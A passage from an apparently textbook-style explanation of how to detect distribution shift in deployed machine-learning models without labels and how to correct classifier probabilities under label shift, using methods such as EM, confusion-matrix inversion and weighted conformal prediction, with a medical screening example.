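Another approach is to train a domain classifier on half of the data to tell old inputs from new ones, and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it can only guess. On 200 held-out inputs, guessing gets about 100 right, and gets 113 or more right less than 5% of the time. The classifier also ranks the inputs by how typical they are of the new data, so an engineer can look at the most typical ones.

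In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on small photographs and handwritten digits. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and the removal of examples from one class. The table gives the share of tests that detected the shift at the 0.05 level.

| Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
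| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| MMD on class probabilities | 35% | 50% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best test overall uses the outputs that a deployed classifier already produces. In theory, it should work under label shift, because a change in class frequencies must change the distribution of those outputs if the model distinguishes the classes well enough. Rabanser and colleagues found that the test also worked well for other shifts. It can still miss changes, since different mixes of inputs can produce the same outputs. Weak shifts were hard to detect at any sample size, and faint noise went undetected in 90% of tests even with 10,000 images.

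### Checking every day

These tests assume a single check on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that checking a stable model every day at the 0.05 level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year. If the daily checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds one half by day 14, and a year of checks produces about 18 on average. Dividing 0.05 by the number of checks fixes this only if that number is known beforehand. With 365 checks, the daily level falls to 0.00014, and real changes take longer to detect.

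A test based on betting can run indefinitely. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, called a conformal test martingale. A version of it works on unlabelled inputs.

1. Give each new input a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the nearest earlier example.
2. Compute its p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
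3. Start with an imaginary dollar. Before seeing each p-value $p$, use the earlier ones to choose a bet $\epsilon$ of −1, 0 or 1.
4. Multiply the money by $1+\epsilon\,(p-0.5)$.

With a bet of −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1 under any strategy, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever holding $c$ dollars. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, however long it runs.

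After a change, unusual inputs produce small p-values and the money grows. Eighteen p-values of 0.2 in a row would turn one dollar into more than 100. But a monitor that has lost most of its money during a long quiet period takes longer to react. Farran's version spreads its money over every possible starting date. Prinster and colleagues also offer a faster variant that guarantees only a minimum average time until a false alarm. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) covers the narrower case where only the class frequencies can change.

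### Changes that do no harm

Many real changes do not reduce accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that was supposed to be split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not hurt the classifier. They also trained a model on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on the same objects photographed from the other side. The statistical tests detected this change too, and accuracy again did not suffer.

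Large samples make harmless changes more likely to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 2 percentage points is statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. Operators will soon ignore such alarms, so researchers have tried to build monitors that respond only to harm, usually defined as a rise in the model's error rate.

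### Disagreement among plausible models

Many models can fit the source data equally well but disagree on other data, where the source labels can't show which is right. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use this idea to build a monitor called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. D3M needs no target labels and, after set-up, no source data.

1. Train a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible raw scores for each class instead of a single one. The average prediction serves as the deployed model, and random draws stand in for rival models.
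2. Take a small batch of held-out source inputs and draw 5,000 rival sets of answers. Record the largest share of inputs on which any rival differs from the deployed model.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to learn how much the figure varies when nothing has changed.
4. Compute the same figure for a batch of recent target inputs, and raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the stored values.

The argument for using disagreement assumes that correct answers follow the same rule in the source and the target, which excludes concept shift, and that one of the rivals is always right. If a shift causes the deployed model to make more errors in the target, the model must then disagree more often with that perfect rival. Disagreement with a rival can also rise when the shift is harmless, because the rival may be the one that is wrong on the new inputs.

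Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap with a lemma that increased disagreement between two models implies increased error, but its condition is never met when the inputs have changed. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the size of the input shift, where size means the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which the models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can't rise by more than the size of the shift. The evidence linking alarms to harm is therefore experimental.

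D3M can also miss a harmful shift. It uses only the largest disagreement between the deployed model and any rival, which may already be as large on source data as on target data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case D3M detects a harmful shift about as rarely as it gives a false alarm, no matter how many inputs it receives. This case is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

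They tested D3M and several other methods, including a shift test on the model's outputs, on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm.

| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 | D3M, 50 | D3M, 200 | Output test, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 99% | 46% |
| Newly collected photographs of the same ten classes | 40% | 45% | 74% | 99% | 12% |
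| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 87% |

Results on small batches varied widely between repeated runs. For the heart patients, the detection rate at 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. The average detection rates are probably also optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly for high detection on these shifts and reported only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on fresh source data. A hospital could check the false-alarm rate in the same way, but it can't tune the settings on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

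D3M also did well on a harmless change. Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included patients over 85, its performance fell, and both D3M and the competing methods raised alarms. But the false-alarm level applies to each check separately, so weekly checks at the 10% level would produce about five false alarms a year.

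### Predicting the model's mistakes

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's errors. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model may only need to recognise the groups of cases that the first handles badly. They set up the second model with labelled source data and use no labels from the target data.

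The second model doesn't have to predict the size of each error accurately. It flags cases whose predicted error is above a cut-off, chosen so that most flagged cases have large errors, and the monitor tracks the share of target cases flagged. Suppose 10% of source cases have large errors. The second model correctly flags 6.5% of all source cases and falsely flags another 1.5%, for a total of 8%. In the target, it flags 15%. If false flags still make up at most 1.5% of all cases, at least 13.5% of target cases have large errors, compared with 10% in the source. The monitor raises an alarm when the increase is larger than sampling error can explain. Its error margins hold at all times simultaneously, so repeated checks do not inflate the false-alarm rate.

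The guarantee assumes that false flags don't become more common in the target. Amoukou and colleagues argue that violations are small in realistic settings, but nobody can check this without labels. If a hospital starts to receive patients whom the second model wrongly considers difficult, the alarm will be false.

Their experiments use a more sensitive version, which compares the 13.5% with the 6.5% of source cases that were correctly flagged. Because the same 1.5 points of false flags appear on both sides of the comparison, this tests whether the flagged share has risen above 8%. The method is therefore a shift test on one carefully chosen feature. Its guarantee covers only large errors that the second model catches, and these can become more common even while the total number of large errors falls.

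Amoukou and colleagues simulated more than 7,000 shifts in four datasets, including house prices and credit applications, by leaving certain groups out of the training data and then gradually reintroducing them. The second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Even so, the monitor caught 83% of the shifts that the same test detected when given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that tracked the average predicted error caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

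Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from one US state's 2014 census data and tested them on other states and later years. Only 1.9% of the monitor's alarms were false, so an alarm in that setting would have been strong evidence of harm, but the monitor caught only 48% of the shifts that raised the error rate.

### Testing whether reweighting works

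WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, tests whether a correction for covariate shift is good enough. Its main monitor uses target labels. It scores each input together with its true answer, for example by the size of the prediction error, so it has to wait for that answer.

A secondary monitor uses only the inputs and bets on their p-values as described above. When it detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones and estimates importance weights from its output. The main monitor then compares each new score with the old scores, giving more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become more common. If the weights are right and the probability of each answer given an input is unchanged, these weighted p-values are again equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the money grows, that is therefore evidence that the weights are wrong or that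 concept shift has occurred. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor does not, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept shift. If both raise alarms, they diagnose an input shift too extreme to correct, although concept shift combined with a change in inputs would also trigger both.

On medical-spending data with a harmless input shift, the unweighted monitor raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. The old prediction intervals contained the true value more often after the shift, so the unweighted monitor was reacting to an improvement. Prinster and colleagues then simulated concept shifts in three datasets. With the chance of ever giving a false alarm held to 1%, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases to detect them, while a method that directly tracks how often the intervals miss the true value needed 537 to 803.

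The false-alarm guarantee assumes the estimated weights are exactly right. Earlier versions of the paper omitted a necessary condition from the general theorem. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected this, and the condition holds automatically in the covariate-shift setting they test.

### Monitors that use a few labels

Labels for a small random sample can replace the assumptions that label-free monitors need. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels in each round with many labels guessed by another model, such as a large language model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

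$$\hat R=\hat R^{\,\text{guessed}}_{\text{unlabelled}}+\bigl(\hat R^{\,\text{true}}_{\text{labelled}}-\hat R^{\,\text{guessed}}_{\text{labelled}}\bigr).$$

Suppose the deployed model's error rate on 1,000 unlabelled cases is 8%, judged by guessed labels. On 100 labelled cases, its error rate is 14% by the true labels and 9% by the guessed ones. The guessed labels understate the error by 5 points, and adding that to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%. This estimate is right on average even if the guesses are poor. Good guesses make it more precise, so it can trigger an alarm earlier than the true labels alone could.

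The monitor raises an alarm when the average error since deployment is clearly above the source error plus a tolerance. The bound on its false-alarm rate holds for any kind of shift, however good or bad the guesses are, but only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the target. A bank that learns only whether accepted applicants repaid their loans does not have such a sample.

Farran's method tests calibration directly and needs the outcome of every case it monitors. For each case, it computes the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the model's calibration is stable, the distribution of these probabilities stays the same over time, and the monitor bets that it will change. The method therefore detects a change in calibration but does not flag a model that has been equally overconfident from the start.

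### Changes that leave the inputs alone

In the earlier hypertension example, suppose 15% of patients have readings between the new diagnostic limit and the old one. A model that was always right is now wrong about all of these patients. If the mix of readings stays the same, the rival models in D3M disagree as often as before, and the error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues flags the same share of cases. Any alarm from these methods, or from any other method that uses only inputs, would be a coincidence.

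Solozobov ran this test on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. Four label-free monitors tracked the applicants' features, the model's scores, its confidence and the spread of its probabilities. The monitors responded strongly when Solozobov altered the applicants' features, but their readings didn't change at all when only the repayment outcomes were altered. This result was guaranteed because the monitors don't use the outcomes. It confirms that the software works as designed, but it doesn't measure how common such shifts are.

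WATCH's main monitor and prediction-powered monitoring can detect the new hypertension rule because they use diagnoses made after it took effect, but only if those diagnoses follow the new rule. If the guessed labels follow the old rule, the true labels in the random sample correct for that.

### Acting on alarms and on silence

An alarm from a shift test shows only that the inputs have changed. It justifies an investigation, starting with ordinary causes such as a broken sensor or a new file format. It doesn't identify the kind of shift, so it can't justify applying a particular correction to the probabilities. An alarm from D3M or an error predictor is a stronger reason to suspect harm. If mistakes have serious consequences, it may justify passing more cases to people, or even stopping the model, until someone has checked.

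The most informative next step is usually to label some of the new inputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling those that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. Because this method tests the model on the most unusual cases, it may exaggerate the overall damage. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If the error rate on the source data was 10%, one could label 100 random cases and treat 16 or more errors as evidence of harm. This rule would give a false alarm about 4% of the time and would catch a doubling of the error rate about 87% of the time. Detecting smaller increases takes many more labels.

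The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because the monitor may have seen too few inputs, or the change may affect only the labels. Monitors that track the average error since deployment also react slowly after a long period of low error. If a model has made 10% errors on its first 10,000 cases and then begins to make 20%, the average reaches 12% only after another 2,500 cases.

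Even a perfect accuracy monitor can fail to detect that a model's confidence estimates have become inaccurate. In the screening example, label shift left accuracy unchanged, so the monitor would correctly raise no alarm, although the model now greatly overstated the risk of illness after a positive test.

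## How can probabilities be corrected when only the class frequencies have changed?

In the screening example, the clinic can correct its overstated risk estimates if label shift caused the error. It needs an estimate of how common illness is now and a formula that uses this estimate to adjust the old probabilities.

### When the new frequencies are known

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $y$ for an input $x$ in the source ($s$) and in the target ($t$):

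$$p_s(y\mid x)=\frac{p_s(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{p_s(x)}, \qquad p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{p_t(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{p_t(x)}.$$

Under label shift, $p(x\mid y)$ is the same in both, so dividing the second equation by the first removes it. What remains is the old posterior, the ratio of new to old class frequency, $w(y)=p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, and a factor $p_s(x)/p_t(x)$ that is the same for every class. To correct the posterior, one multiplies each class's old probability by its ratio and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

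$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,p_s(y\mid x)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p_s(j\mid x)}$$

For the screening test, these ratios are the label-shift weights found earlier, 0.2 for illness and 1.8 for health. After a positive test, multiplying the old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 by these weights gives 0.16 and 0.36, and dividing by their sum gives a probability of illness of 0.31, as before. After a negative test, the same steps give 0.03.

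Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the model's predicted class. Even after a positive test, a patient is now more likely to be healthy than ill, so the corrected model classifies everyone as healthy and its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. A clinic that wants to find ill patients should therefore use the probabilities instead of the predicted class, because they still distinguish patients with a 31% risk from those with a 3% risk.

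Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that the formula also holds for groups of inputs with similar model outputs, so it does not require the exact probability for every input. For example, if 80% of a group was ill in the source data, the formula gives the share that is ill in the target data.

Sometimes the new frequencies come from an outside source. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, describe a country that has records of how common each subtype of a disease is but never took the measurements that the model needs. Such records can also be used to check the assumption of label shift, because the corrected probabilities must average to the known frequencies. Suppose the clinic learned that 35.6% of its patients were ill, while 26% tested positive. The formula would give probabilities of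 0.69 after a positive test and 0.12 after a negative one. These average only 26.9%, so either the shift was not a pure label shift or the old probabilities were wrong.

Heiser and colleagues propose a different correction for such cases, adjusting the probabilities until their average matches the known frequencies. If those frequencies are exact, the adjustment never increases the chosen error measure, such as the Brier score, under any kind of shift. Here the old probabilities already average 35.6%, so the method would not change them.

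### Estimating the frequencies with the EM algorithm

Usually the clinic doesn't know the new frequencies and has to estimate them. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, alternate between two calculations. They use the current estimate of how many patients are ill to correct each patient's probability, then use the corrected probabilities to re-estimate how many are ill. Their method is a case of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general technique for data with missing values, which here are the labels.

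1. Start with the source frequencies, $\pi_y^{(0)}=p_s(y)$.
2. Correct the model's probabilities for every target input $x_k$ as if the current estimate were true:

$$p^{(r)}(y\mid x_k)=\frac{\dfrac{\pi_y^{(r)}}{p_s(y)}\,p_s(y\mid x_k)}{\sum_j \dfrac{\pi_j^{(r)}}{p_s(j)}\,p_s(j\mid x_k)}$$

3. Average the corrected probabilities over all $N$ target inputs to get the next estimate:

$$\pi_y^{(r+1)}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p^{(r)}(y\mid x_k)$$

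4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The table shows the algorithm at work on the screening test, where 26% of patients test positive.

| Updates so far | Estimated share ill | Probability of illness after a positive test | After a negative test | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.217 |
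| 3 | 0.217 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 0.119 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.115 |
| 20 | 0.103 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.102 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.100 |

The first new estimate, 35.6%, is also the answer under covariate shift, because both calculations average the old posteriors. Under label shift this figure is too high, because the old posteriors were calculated for a population in which half of all patients are ill. Each round moves the estimate further from 50%, until the average of the corrected probabilities equals the frequency used to calculate them.

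The algorithm should run until its estimate settles, because it needs more updates when the classes are harder to tell apart. Five updates were enough in a simulation by Saerens and colleagues, but in the screening example five updates only bring the estimate down to 16%, and reaching 10.0% takes about 30.

Averaging probabilities is essential. Suppose the clinic instead counted the patients whose most likely class was illness, corrected the probabilities using that count, and counted again. The first count would be 26%. At that frequency, a positive patient still has a 58% chance of being ill, so the second count would also be 26% and the procedure would stop. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) shows that CDE-Iterate, which repeatedly counts in this way, can miss the true frequencies even with unlimited data. The EM algorithm does not have this fault.

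### Why the procedure works

The EM algorithm looks for the class frequencies that make the observed target inputs most probable. Under label shift, the probability of an input $x_k$ is the sum of $\pi_y\,p(x_k\mid y)$ over the classes. Estimating $p(x_k\mid y)$ directly would be very hard for something like an X-ray, but Bayes' rule lets one replace it with $p_s(y\mid x_k)\,p_s(x_k)/p_s(y)$. The logarithm of the probability of all the inputs together, called the log-likelihood, is then

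$$\ell(\pi)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p_s(x_k)+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sum_y \pi_y\,\frac{p_s(y\mid x_k)}{p_s(y)}.$$

The first sum does not depend on $\pi$, so it doesn't affect which frequencies are best. Apart from $\pi$, the second contains only the model's outputs and the old frequencies. The method therefore needs no model of the inputs, and the computation per update doesn't depend on image size.

For the screening test, the second sum divided by the number of patients is

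$$0.26\,\log(0.4+1.2\,\pi)+0.74\,\log(1.6-1.2\,\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the share who are ill. It equals 0 at the old share of 50%, rises to 0.069 and 0.097 after the first two updates, and peaks at 0.120 when the share is 10%.

The same calculation can also test whether the class frequencies have changed. Saerens and colleagues double the total gain in log-likelihood and compare it with a chi-squared distribution. For 1,000 patients, the result is 240, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 only 1% of the time. They recommend correcting the probabilities only if the test detects a change. But the test assumes label shift, and would give the same result if the cause were covariate shift.

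Saerens and colleagues warned that the algorithm might stop at a local maximum, a peak lower than the highest one. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) prove in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that it cannot. Each term in the second sum is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, because it is the logarithm of a linear function of the frequencies. A sum of concave functions is also concave, and a concave function has no lower peaks. The log-likelihood also has an upper limit if every class occurs in the source, so the algorithm reaches the global maximum. The starting frequencies must all be above zero, because a class that starts at zero stays there.

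### When there is only one answer

Even though the log-likelihood is concave, it can have a flat top, where many different class frequencies fit equally well. Suppose a test is positive for half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones. The log-likelihood is then the same for every share of ill patients. The EM algorithm would return the source frequency after one update, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the frequency had not changed.

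In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove that, with unlimited data, the true frequencies are the only maximum under two conditions. First, the model is calibrated on the source for all classes at once, meaning that among cases given the same full list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as the list states. Poor calibration can make the algorithm's estimates badly wrong, as the next section explains. Second, the distributions of the model's outputs in the different classes are linearly independent, so no class's distribution is a combination of the others.

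With two classes, the second condition only requires the model's outputs to be distributed differently in each class. With three, it can fail even when all three distributions differ. Suppose the distribution of a model's outputs for bacterial pneumonia is an even mix of its distributions for viral pneumonia and healthy lungs. A population with 20% bacterial cases, 40% viral cases and 40% healthy lungs would then produce the same distribution of outputs as one with no bacterial cases, 50% viral cases and 50% healthy lungs.

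The number of possible outputs also matters, because a test with two results can determine the frequencies of two classes but not of three. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the label is a real number and the input takes only a few values. In that case, the EM algorithm reproduces the target inputs exactly, but the label frequencies it finds depend on where it started.

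### Inverting the confusion matrix

The equation that first gave 10% for the screening test is another way to find the new frequencies. It uses the model's answers but not its probabilities. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) presents a version for any number of classes, called black box shift estimation.

1. On held-out source data, find the share of all cases in which the model answers $i$ and the truth is $j$. These shares form the confusion matrix $C$.
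2. On the target, find the share of cases $q_i$ in which the model answers $i$.
3. Find the ratios $w$ that make the reweighted source answers match the target answers, by solving $Cw=q$.

For the screening test, the equations are

$$0.4\,w_{\text{ill}}+0.1\,w_{\text{healthy}}=0.26, \qquad 0.1\,w_{\text{ill}}+0.4\,w_{\text{healthy}}=0.74.$$

The solution is 0.2 and 1.8, so the new share of ill patients is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, as before. The Bayes formula then corrects the individual probabilities.

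The method requires label shift, source examples of every class found in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. The model may be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the final step, correcting its probabilities, still needs good probabilities to start from. Lipton and colleagues found after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published the idea in 1966.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios. The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which shrinks as the model gets worse at separating the classes. For the screening test, the eigenvalue is 0.3. For a test that is positive for 60% of the ill and 40% of the healthy, it is 0.1, which makes the bound nine times as large.

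In small samples, the equations can have impossible solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives an example with the same error rates as the screening test. If every patient in a small target sample tests positive, the equations give 133% ill and −33% healthy. A common fix is to replace negative values with zero. Sipka and colleagues instead search among valid frequencies for those that make the observed answers most probable.

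The EM algorithm averages probabilities, so it never estimates a negative class frequency. When matrix inversion gives a clearly negative frequency in a large sample, that result rules out label shift. The EM algorithm's estimate would instead move towards zero, with no indication that the label shift assumption had failed.

### How the two methods are related

According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), researchers still regard matrix inversion and the EM algorithm as the two leading approaches for a model that has already been trained. Garg and colleagues show that both reweight the source classes until a summary of the inputs has the same distribution as in the target. Matrix inversion uses the model's answer as the summary and matches the share of each answer exactly. The EM algorithm uses the model's full list of probabilities and finds the closest match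 by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The screening test has only two results, so both methods use the same information and reach the same estimate.

Matrix inversion and EM differ when the model's outputs are more finely graded. Suppose a laboratory reports four grades, from strongly positive to strongly negative. Ill patients receive these grades in proportions of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and healthy patients in proportions of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. Counting both positive grades as "ill" gives the same confusion matrix as before. With 1,000 unlabelled patients, of whom 10% are ill, and exactly known source rates, the standard error of the estimated share is about 2.3 percentage points for matrix inversion and 1.9 for EM. Matrix inversion would need about 50% more patients to match EM's precision, because it counts strong and weak positives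 the same way.

Garg and colleagues confirmed that this lost detail explains the difference. They replaced each of the model's outputs with the class frequencies among source cases that received the same answer, then maximised the likelihood. This was about as accurate as matrix inversion, so EM's advantage comes from the finer probabilities, not its use of likelihood.

With either method, uncertainty in the estimated class frequencies carries over to the corrected probabilities. If the clinic has 1,000 labelled source patients and 1,000 unlabelled target patients, the 95% margin of error on its 10% estimate is about 7 percentage points. A true share of 3% would mean an 11% chance of illness after a positive test, and a share of 17% would mean 45%. The corrected figure of 31% is therefore imprecise, though much better than the uncorrected 80%.

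### Prediction sets under label shift

The same ratios can correct conformal prediction sets. Suppose a calibration set contains 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, and the threshold on the nonconformity score is 0.6. The true label scores at most 0.6 for 85% of the ill and 95% of the healthy, so coverage is 90%. If 90% of target patients are ill, coverage falls to 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 95%, or 86%. The ratios are 1.8 for the ill and 0.2 for the healthy. Weighting each calibration example by its class's ratio gives the same 86% at a threshold of 0.6, so the threshold has to rise until the weighted share of examples scoring at or below it reaches 90%.

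Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into an exact rule. The new case also needs a weight, but this depends on its unknown label, so the method tries every label in turn. For a candidate label $y$, the threshold $\tau(y)$ is the lowest score at which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le\tau(y)} w(Y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(Y_i)+w(y)}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

where $s_i$ and $Y_i$ are the score and true label of calibration example $i$. The prediction set contains $y$ if its score for the new input is at most $\tau(y)$. If no score satisfies the condition, the set always contains $y$. This happens when a class has become much more common and the calibration set is small. With a total calibration weight of 99 and $\alpha=0.1$, any class that is more than 11 times as common as before appears in every set.

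If the ratios are exact, these sets contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, tested this in a simulation with numerical labels and known ratios. At the largest shift, coverage fell to 83.9% for unweighted sets with a 90% target, but stayed at 90% for weighted sets. Choi left out the new case's own weight, which makes little difference with 2,000 calibration examples. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports that ratios estimated by either maximum likelihood or a confusion matrix also restored lost coverage.

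When the ratios are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas guarantee coverage only as the amount of data used to estimate them grows without limit. Li, Han and Ma (2026) found in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* that coverage fell well short of 90% when they estimated the ratios from 100 labelled source cases and 100 unlabelled target cases, even though the estimates were right on average.

A method that improves on the one in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) allows for every plausible set of ratios. It computes a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each share of target answers, and keeps all ratios compatible with these intervals. For each label, it then uses the highest threshold that any of these ratios would give. If the true ratios are among those kept with probability at least $1-\delta$, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\delta$ for any sample size.

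This caution makes the prediction sets larger. In the screening example, with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled patients, the method at 95% confidence would allow any share of ill patients from 0 to about 26%. The guarantee still depends on label shift. When Li and colleagues moved a model from street photographs taken in Singapore to ones taken in Boston, where label shift probably does not hold, coverage was below 90% even with the true ratios.

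A simpler method sets a separate threshold for each class on source data, so it doesn't need the ratios. Under label shift, ill patients have the same distribution of scores in the target as in the source, and so do healthy patients. Coverage is therefore at least 90% for each class and for any mixture of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this guarantee is exact for finite samples and requires no estimate of the new frequencies. It also applies to each class separately, whereas the weighted method only guarantees average coverage. However, the sets are often larger when classes overlap, and every class needs enough calibration examples of its own. Separate thresholds are the safer choice when there are few classes and plenty of labelled source data.

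## When does the class-frequency correction make things worse?

The correction starts from the model's old probabilities, so these need to be right for the source, as they were in the screening example. Suppose instead that the model is overconfident and gives a 90% chance of illness after a positive test and 10% after a negative one, while the right figures for the source are still 80% and 20%.

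### Poor calibration on the source

The EM algorithm never sees the test's true error rates. It works only from the model's probabilities, which imply that the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Since 26% of the new patients test positive, the algorithm arrives at the share $\pi$ that satisfies

$$0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.26,$$

which is 20%, twice the true share. The corrected probability of illness after a positive test is then 0.69 instead of 0.31. Testing more patients doesn't help, because the estimate only settles more firmly on 20%.

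An underconfident model causes the opposite error. If it gives a 70% chance of illness after a positive test and 30% after a negative one, its probabilities imply that at least 30% of any population will test positive. The observed rate of 26% is too low to fit any share of ill patients, so the EM algorithm sets that share to zero, the nearest limit, and the corrected model gives every patient a 0% chance of illness.

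In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg and colleagues derive a formula for this error in a setting like the screening test, with two equally common source classes and a test that is equally accurate for both. If $a$ is the model's accuracy on the source and $c$ is its confidence, the error in the estimated share is

$$|\hat\pi-\pi|=\frac{|1-2\pi|\;|a-c|}{|2c-1|},$$

as long as the estimate stays between 0 and 1. (Their version adds up the errors in both class ratios, which makes it four times as large.) For the overconfident model, this gives 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.10. The error is proportional to the calibration error $|a-c|$ and also to the size of the shift, so the same overconfidence does most damage when the class frequencies have changed most.

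Inverting the confusion matrix still correctly finds that 10% of patients are ill, because it uses only the model's answers. But the Bayes formula then starts from 0.9 instead of 0.8 and gives 0.50 after a positive test. *ELSA* (Tian, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) has the same limit. It estimates the class ratios by solving linear equations and needs no calibration step.

With three or more classes, calibrating the probability of each class separately does not guarantee that the EM algorithm will recover the target class frequencies. Garg and colleagues construct a model that is calibrated in this way but whose full list of probabilities is wrong for particular inputs. The true target frequencies are 80%, 10% and 10%, but EM estimates 83.5%, 8.0% and 8.4% even with unlimited data.

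### Why temperature scaling is not enough

Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence, but it can't correct a model that gives one class too much probability overall. Suppose the screening model gives a 0.9 probability of illness after a positive test and 0.3 after a negative one. In the source data, half of all patients test positive, so the model's average probability of illness is 0.6, although only half of the patients are ill.

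Suppose the clinic applies the EM algorithm to a new group in which nothing has changed. The algorithm starts from the true source frequency of 50% and estimates that 81% of the new group are ill. The corrected probabilities are 0.98 after a positive test and 0.65 after a negative one. The model now classifies everyone as ill, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

Alexandari and colleagues found this kind of bias in temperature-scaled networks and proposed two remedies. The first, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds a constant $b_k$ for each class:

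$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T+b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T+b_j)}$$

As in ordinary temperature scaling, one chooses the temperature and the class constants that make the labels in the calibration set most probable. After fitting, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the calibration set. In the example, a temperature of 1.1 and a constant of −0.6 for illness change 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.2, which no temperature alone can do.

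The second remedy is to calculate the old class frequencies by averaging the model's predictions on held-out source data instead of counting labels. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no shift, the EM algorithm returns the old frequencies only if one calculates them this way. In the example, the algorithm would start at 60% and stop there, because the predictions still average 60%. All ratios would be 1, so the probabilities would not change. This leaves the original bias in place but adds no new error.

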